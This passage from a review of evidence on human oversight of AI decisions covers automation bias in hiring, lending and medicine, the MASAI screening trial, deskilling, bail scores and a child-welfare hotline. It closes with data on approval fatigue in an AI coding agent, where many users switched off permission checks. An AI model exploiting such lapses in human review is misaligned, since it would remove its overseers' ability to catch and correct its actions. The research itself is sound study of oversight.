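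Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. Lawmakers do not need to know in advance which precautions are best, since the company has a reason to find out. Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), showed that this incentive is too weak when the company could not pay for all the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully. An applicant who never learns that software discriminated against her will not sue. Compulsory insurance helps when a company could not pay, though insurers struggle to price a disaster that has never happened.

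The newest proposal is O'Keefe and Frazier's "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a rule now but it takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. They expect AI systems to take over much of this work, such as running evaluations, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. In the hiring example, if automation cut the cost of testing from €2 million to €100,000, the expected penalty of €750,000 would be more than enough to make testing worthwhile. Cheaper compliance thus makes weak enforcement more effective, and it also reduces the advantage of large companies over small ones.

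A model could become dangerous well before software can carry out the required safety tests and make compliance cheap, and the rule would protect nobody in the meantime. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that some costs will remain after automation, such as those of redesigning an unsafe product or delaying its release. And if one AI system tests another, a person still has to decide whether to trust the result, with the same p, d and f as before.

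## Experiments on people who check AI decisions

In an experiment, the researchers know the right answer to every case, so they can count the errors that a reviewer catches, misses and adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and together. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from the 5,126 found in a search.

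### People with AI, compared with either alone

The experiments used different units, such as the share of images classified correctly or the error in a predicted price. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two average scores as a multiple of the usual spread in scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that keeps small samples from exaggerating the gap. For example, if loan officers get 70 percent of cases right alone and 75 percent with software, with a standard deviation of 10 points and 20 officers in each group, g is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

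Across 370 such effects, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). A hospital giving its doctors an AI tool would care most about the comparison with people alone. A law that requires human review adds a person to an AI system, so the relevant comparison is with the AI alone, and the result depends on which is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46 relative to people alone). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

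Two tasks in the collection show the difference well because they had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI alone made 27 errors per 100 cases on each task. Human involvement raised that to 31 for the hotel reviews and cut it to 10 for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Participants could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for deciding who was right when they disagreed with the AI. The meta-analysis didn't test this hypothesis.

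Results also depended on the type of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). Most oversight duties concern decisions of this kind. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the two together did somewhat better than either alone (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effects that gain could be due to chance.

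The results behind these averages vary greatly between experiments. The averages also mostly give all errors equal weight, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a hospital or court might reasonably keep a person involved to catch rare, very serious mistakes even if overall accuracy falls. An employer can choose "the better of the two" only after measuring both, and few do this before they appoint a reviewer.

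Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same research group, puts the gain over people alone at 0.53 across 1,955 effects. Only 171 of these came with a test of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. For more than nine in ten effects, researchers therefore could not tell whether adding a person improved on the AI's own results.

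There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people who got 55.5 percent of questions right on their own worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and scored higher than the model did alone. They also improved on questions the model could not solve, which they could not have done by copying its answers. But they were conversing with the model, and a reviewer who receives a finished recommendation to approve or reject has less opportunity to do so.

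### Whether reviewers learn when to trust the AI

The typical experiment in the Vaccaro collection gave each participant about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback afterwards on which answers were right, whereas a loan officer handles thousands of cases over the years. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* that this makes human review look worse than it is. They checked all 74 papers and found only 10 in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

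Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its recommendations, for instance by listing the factors behind them. When people got explanations but no feedback, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31), but they did better when people got both (g = 0.30). A plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations go with correct answers, while without it they can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing.

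The evidence for the gain is weak. The estimate rests on 24 effects, and its margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the tasks with feedback may have differed in other ways too. Berger and colleagues call their results "by no means definitive".

Doctors also often kept following an AI system's wrong classifications, despite feedback that contradicted them, in two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, which Khusainov (2026) describes on the Russian news site Medical Insider. The 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The AI system sorted each fictional patient into a group supposedly more or less sensitive to the drug, the doctor decided whether to prescribe it, and then the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. In one experiment,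 the doctors did not notice that the drug had no effect.

Both findings can be right. People can easily learn from being told that an answer was wrong. Learning whether a drug works is harder, because a patient may recover without it or fail to recover with it, so a doctor needs many cases to see a pattern. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help less when it is noisy or late. A radiologist who gets the biopsy result a week later can therefore learn much more easily than a loan officer, who may wait years to see whether a customer repays.

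### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

Two large experiments tested whether human reviewers stop an AI system from discriminating. In both, they failed to do so, but in seemingly opposite ways.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment, run for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received money, which was then tripled, and decided how much to return to the lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers trained AI models on the results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education,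 income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between two applicants in each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had actually done. Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them, and those with AI then saw the model's preferences in the same format. Users of the generic model also read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

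The AI had little influence on the professionals' choices. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Instead, the professionals earned no more than colleagues who had no AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Their own preferences, including one for applicants of their own nationality, shaped their choices as much with either model as without AI.

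*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people came closer to imitating the AI. The study asked 528 members of the American public to screen résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them set the bias themselves.

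Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the recommendations were moderately biased, at a level modelled on real AI systems, participants copied the bias almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74 percent of the time and participants did so 75 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, participants' choices reversed too. Participants resisted measurably only when the AI recommended every candidate of one race and none of the other, and even then they followed it about 90 percent of the time for high-status jobs. Some participants who described the recommendations as poor still shifted towards the group the AI favoured.

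Differences in design explain much of the contrast between the two experiments. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so participants had no reason of their own to prefer one, and the recommendation broke the tie. They paid everyone $8.65 whatever they chose, and said only that they wanted to compare human and AI recommendations and see whether AI made decisions more efficient. Participants so had no reason to look for racial bias, and a biased shortlist of qualified people would have looked sensible. In the European experiment, the applicants differed in ways the professionals cared about, money was at stake, and the professionals had stated their own preferences and read about the AI's before they began. All of this encourages people to rely on their own judgement, including their prejudices. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it's impossible to say which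 matters most.

The results also conflict less than they seem to. Without AI, the European professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference. With the generic model, they discriminated against women, even though they followed it only loosely and had read what it favoured. A weak influence in the same direction over many decisions is enough to change who gets hired.

The American experiment is probably the better guide to how a recruiter skims a ranked list under time pressure, and the European one to how a loan officer with firm views about borrowers decides. A rule that only requires a human reviewer treats both situations alike. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review.

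### Doctors with faulty advice

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine, because researchers can plant an error and see whether the doctor corrects it. The effect predates today's AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33 to 48 percent of a computer's incorrect advice on mammograms. It also cites a 2003 study of heart tracings, in which occasional bad advice made physicians far less accurate than they were without help.

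Experience helps people catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, breaks down by experience the results of the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
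|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, a radiologist could rate the mammogram correctly only by overruling it, so the last column shows the share of wrong suggestions each group caught. The most experienced group caught more than twice as many as the least experienced but still missed over half.

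Part of what researchers call automation bias may be an ordinary willingness to accept advice, whether from a machine or a person. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians looked at chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI system. Inaccurate advice made the diagnoses worse under either label. A second human opinion would therefore carry some of the same risk.

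Doctors can still be misled by AI errors when they have been trained in AI and are free to ignore its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

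Assessors scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those given advice with the planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. About 70 percent of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to the journal digest NEJM Clinician.

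The trial had no group working without AI, so the gap reflects both physicians who were misled by bad advice and physicians who missed the good advice that the comparison group received. It doesn't show that these physicians would have done better without the AI. Errors were also more common than they would be in a clinic, where a useful tool would not be seriously wrong in half of all cases.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps, from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58 percent.

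The results are mixed, though Neely takes them as a failure of oversight. At the start, the physicians were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, so the AI would have done better alone. At the end, the AI was always wrong, but physicians overruled it and gave the correct answer in more than half the cases. Review lowered accuracy by about nine points while the system worked and raised it by about 58 once the system had completely broken down. If all errors count equally and the system is always in one of these two states, review does more good than harm only when the system is broken more than about 13 percent of the time. A hospital could detect such a breakdown with far less effort by running a few recordings with known diagnoses through the system every morning.

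The physicians were worse at noticing that the system as a whole had deteriorated. Only 12.5 percent mentioned it unprompted, and 37.5 percent did when the researchers asked directly. Many must have rejected one answer after another without concluding that the tool was faulty. In a hospital, they would have protected some of their own patients but made no report that could protect other physicians' patients.

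Checking text seems no easier than checking a diagnosis. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught a quarter to a third of the factual errors the researchers had planted, and about the same share of the omissions.

### Attempts to make reviewers better

In the heart-sound study, one group of physicians reached their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a common suggestion that psychologists call cognitive forcing. By Neely's account, this group did no better overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, it did worse, with 52 percent correct against 65 percent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. Some of that gap may be chance, since the study had only 48 physicians. Physicians whose first impression was mistaken may also have become surer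 of it when the AI agreed.

The European hiring and lending experiment used a mild version of the same technique, since the professionals stated their preferences before they saw any recommendation. They stayed independent of the AI, and most of them lost money as a result. Judging first can make people less deferential without making them more accurate, because they may keep bad judgements as well as good ones. It might work better if somebody else combined the person's answer with the AI's. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have a well-documented record of outperforming both.

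Explanations alone have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference on average. The European professionals saw how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but they still didn't use the AI well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This suggests that a link to the laboratory result behind a diagnosis may help a doctor more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning, since the doctor can look at the result and disagree with the diagnosis.

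The most encouraging result comes from warnings tied to particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those without, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

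This is a worthwhile gain from something a hospital could install cheaply. But the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the coloured lights together, so it can't show which helped. Three more AI systems had also taken over much of the physician's work of finding errors. They may be good at catching an error that a researcher deliberately inserted into another model's answer, but less good at catching the mistakes that all language models tend to make. If they missed one, the light would be green, and a physician who had learned to rely on it would have less reason to look further.

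The case for training reviewers is largely untested. Every physician in both of Qazi's trials had taken an AI course, so the trials show that training does not make doctors immune, but not how much worse they would have done without it. Wilson and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of training. Some of their participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations between groups and ideas, before screening résumés, and others took it afterwards. The University of Washington reported that bias dropped 13 percent among those who took it first. In the paper, the order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons was significant, and the 13 percent drop is only a trend. The result justifies a larger trial but is a weak basis for a company's training programme.

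In both discrimination experiments, changing the AI reduced discrimination more than any change to the reviewers. American participants who saw neutral recommendations chose evenly between the races, and in Europe the fair model eliminated the gender gap but not the gap between nationalities. In the lending task, the fair model was less accurate than the generic one, at 84.5 percent against 91.7 percent. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the European results that organisations should continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions instead of depending on individual reviewers.

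### What laboratory tasks leave out

Errors are far more common in these experiments than they should be to reflect real work. The mammogram AI was wrong in 30 percent of the cases that counted, and the diagnostic recommendations in Qazi's trials were wrong in half. Researchers include this many errors because experiments with rarer ones would take too long. If an AI errs in 2 percent of cases, a participant who sees 30 cases will meet less than one error on average. Meeting 12, as the radiologists did, would take 600 cases, or 50 hours at five minutes each. But frequent errors also give people more chances to become suspicious, so detection rates at work could well be lower than in the laboratory.

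Low stakes could distort the results in either direction. A doctor's mistake on a fictional case harms no patient, and the European professionals earned an average of about €6.00 in the hiring task and €4.40 in the lending task. People might check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone or end a career. But they could also approve more readily if a manager wants the queue cleared or if they have the fear of blame that the EDPS describes.

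The participants often lack the experience of real reviewers, too. The Washington study used members of the public, and 38 percent of the physicians in the heart-sound study were still in training. Professionals can do better, as the senior radiologists did. They also know things that a written case leaves out. For example, a family doctor may doubt a recommendation because she has treated the patient for ten years. On the other hand, an hour-long experiment can't reproduce the boredom of a reviewer's third year in the job, or the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected.

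The researchers also chose where to put the errors, so the detection rates above are weak evidence of how well reviewers would check a highly capable system that works against them.

An organisation can remove several of these doubts by running the experiment in its own workplace. Neely suggests slipping known errors into reviewers' normal work, measuring how many they catch, and setting limits beyond which the machine must defer. The reviewers would then face their usual workload and pressures, and nearly the usual rate of errors. Airport security has tested baggage screeners this way for years, by inserting fictional weapons into the X-ray images they see.

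## Human review in hospitals, courts and software work

Hospitals, courts and software companies already have people checking AI output on real cases. The evidence from this work includes randomised trials and ordinary records, and some of it shows human review working better than it does in laboratory studies.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readers or to screening with AI support.

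In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how radiologists and an AI divided the work of reading mammograms. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI could also mark suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more, but radiologists had to read the images without the marks first. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone. A radiologist therefore examined every mammogram, and the AI never cleared or recalled a woman by itself.

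The final results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The table also includes the counts of false alarms and readings from the earlier *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
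|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that surfaced between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers than those without it, with 44 percent fewer readings and only seven more false alarms. They found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4 in the other group.

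The cancers that surface between screenings matter most, because they tend to be aggressive. There were 12 percent fewer of them with AI-supported screening, but the margin of error ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the difference as a reduction caused by AI.

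The 80.5 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 65 more in total. Most likely, AI support led to earlier detection of cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening. It may also have found some that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues offer some reassurance on this, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that adds most to overtreatment.

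The radiologists often overruled the AI. It labelled 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and their instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 38.9 percent. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 they did recall for tests. This shows independence, but not recalling a woman was a mistake if she turned out to have cancer.

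Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence radiologists. A radiologist who knows an image's risk group should be quicker to suspect cancer in a high-risk image and slower to raise a false alarm over a low-risk one. In signal detection theory, the radiologist's criterion moves with the likelihood of disease, as it should. The danger is that when the AI scores a cancer as low risk, one relaxed radiologist now reads the image instead of two alert ones. Invasive lobular cancer, which can look subtle on a mammogram, was the only main tumour type detected less often in the AI group (31 cases against 40), though that difference too could be due to chance.

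The MASAI trial is strong evidence that AI can replace most second readings of mammograms. It is weaker evidence about human oversight. No group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so the trial could not measure how much the radiologists added. It also used one AI system in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

By contrast, an AI stethoscope made no detectable difference to how often British family doctors diagnosed heart failure. The device records a patient's heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and software flags possible heart failure and two other conditions. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 practices to receive the device and training and 109 to carry on as usual. After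 12 months, the practices with the stethoscope had diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of the others, with a margin of error from 0.86 to 1.02.

Clinicians hardly used the AI stethoscope. In the 96 practices, which had about 700,000 registered patients, 972 clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. After a year, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports that Kelshiker told Imperial College London's news service that the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic health records.

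The foundation, which helped to pay for the trial, emphasised a more favourable figure: patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients who were not. This comparison is no longer randomised evidence, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers could link records for only about half of the patients examined. They compared these with selected patients from the other practices, who had seen a doctor in person but had not necessarily had anyone listen to their heart. Under the trial's protocol, published under the same main title, doctors used the device at their own discretion. A doctor who already suspects heart failure is more likely to use it, and those patients would receive more diagnoses even if the device contributed nothing. The researchers adjusted for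 measured differences between the patients, but they could not easily account for a doctor's suspicions.

It's also unclear whether the doctors were wrong to stop using the stethoscope. Two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure did not have it. That may be acceptable when the next step is a blood test, but it gives a busy doctor little reason to persist with an awkward tool. In Sweden, by contrast, the score appeared in the radiologists' usual list of images and reduced their work.

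Letting doctors ignore a machine is meant to protect patients from its mistakes, but it also lets them leave a useful machine unused. Either outcome would comply with a law that only requires doctors to be able to override the machine.

### Do doctors lose their skill?

Bainbridge predicted that people who rely on a machine would get worse at doing the work themselves. The most discussed test of this in medicine involves colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened at four Polish centres when the AI was switched off.

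The centres had introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that turned it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done on the "off" days in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years of experience.

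The study did not assign doctors or patients to the two periods at random, so AI may not be the only cause of the drop of six percentage points in three months. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the doctors may have had less time for each patient. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but had no record of how long doctors spent looking for adenomas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

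In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days when the AI was on, down from 28.4 percent before they had any AI. If the AI had harmed only their unaided work, one would expect the assisted rate to be at least as high as the earlier one. A change in the patients would explain why both rates fell. Budzyń and colleagues instead favor the explanation that exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it. If they are right, earlier trials that compared "on" days with "off" days exaggerated the benefit of AI, because doctors did worse on the "off" days than they would have before using AI.

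The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, found per colonoscopy was almost identical in the two periods (0.062 and 0.063). Any loss in detection was therefore probably concentrated among less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

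| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. In the analysis that adjusted for differences between patients, they lost nearly all of that gain when the AI was removed, so it had taught them little. However, some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change at any point, but the margin of error allows for a fall of about five points after the AI was removed.

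Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish result may therefore reflect a habit of looking less carefully that fades once doctors stop using AI, rather than a lasting loss of ability. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced, though improvement for other reasons over those years could have hidden a decline.

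Bainbridge recommended regular manual practice, but the Polish doctors already had plenty, since they did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If their detection really fell, practice alone did not prevent it. A hospital would do better to measure unaided performance and act on a decline than to assume that a few sessions without AI will maintain everyone's skills. None of these studies tests the more serious form of deskilling, in which a new generation learns the job with AI from the first day and never acquires the skill.

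### Loosening review in stages

Utah is trying a more gradual way to reduce human review. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began there in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026), sets out the schedule:

| Patients | What the physician does |
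|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The physician starts in the loop and later moves closer to a supervisory role. This schedule concentrates effort on the period when least is known about the system, and people don't have to keep reading thousands of correct decisions, as they would under permanent review. The choice of treatment is also cautious, because the AI can pick only from a short list of products applied to the skin, and most mistakes with these should be easy to reverse.

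Reviewing the first 500 cases cannot rule out rare but serious errors. If a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent, assuming the physician notices every error. If the physician notices only half of them, the limit is about 1.2 percent. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not be absent from the first 500 cases. This may be good enough for acne cream, but the same schedule would be much too short for a drug that can kill. Utah already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

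### Judges who see a risk score

Algorithmic advice in American courts often concerns whether an arrested person can safely be released before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, a score widely used for this purpose, combines nine facts about a person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of a risk score for arrested people in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the score for every case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen half. In an early analysis of about 1,900 cases, showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on arrested people's later behaviour. There were signs that it led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones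 for men rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It had little effect on racial differences.

Officials in this court did not rubber-stamp the computer's advice, though critics of human oversight often expect that. But the score had no obvious benefit. Green's objection to the *Loomis* ruling, that a score has no purpose if it does not change decisions, applies here too.

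*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, examined whether the score would have done better without the judge. This is hard to measure because when a judge demands cash bail, nobody sees what the person would have done without it. But when the judge releases someone for whom the score recommended bail, the outcome is visible, and the researchers used those cases to put limits on how well the score would have performed. They found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the score alone generally gave worse results than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen the score. The score also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white people than for white people.

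This is likely because the judge hears from the prosecution and the defence and knows the circumstances of the arrest, while the score uses only the nine facts. One county can't represent all American courts, and "accurate" here means only that bail went to people who would otherwise have missed court or offended again, not that bail was just. Still, this is evidence from real cases that a person should keep the decision.

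### A hotline where staff noticed faulty scores

The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in a program used by the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since 2016 the program has given each report a score from 1 to 20, estimating the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, the program miscalculated some of its inputs, and staff saw scores that were too high or too low without knowing it.

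De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) treated this as an experiment. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the scores the program should have shown and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. Staff had changed their decisions after they began using the program, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even among the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

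The hotline staff had several advantages over the laboratory reviewers, who often followed bad advice. They had spoken to the caller or read the report, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, so they could form a view from information that the fault had not affected. Many had also done the job before the program existed. Like the first operators of Bainbridge's automated plant, they had skills their successors may lack.

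A score counted as "wrong" in the study if it differed from the program's intended output, which may itself be a poor guide to a child's safety. The staff's resistance to faulty scores therefore shows that they could recognise implausible advice, but not that their final decisions were right. They followed faulty scores less often, but still followed some of them.

Staff at the same hotline also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of the county's decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. With staff making the decisions, they differed by 9 points. In interviews, staff described looking at the family's whole situation and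 making allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account. The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers measured it. The result shows that the failures in the two discrimination experiments are not inevitable. Participants in those experiments chose between short profiles of strangers and had no comparable records to consult.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Reviewers have a different task with AI agents. An agent carries out a long job in many steps and may pause for a person's approval before some of them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to require by default that the user click to approve each command or file change.

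Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for a whole job. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But the contrast suggests that people engage far more with a readable proposal at the start of a job than with the fiftieth request to run a command.

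About 62 percent of users had at some time switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Requiring constant approval can therefore result in no review at all. The underlying problem, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, is that people who must approve many routine actions stop paying close attention to them.

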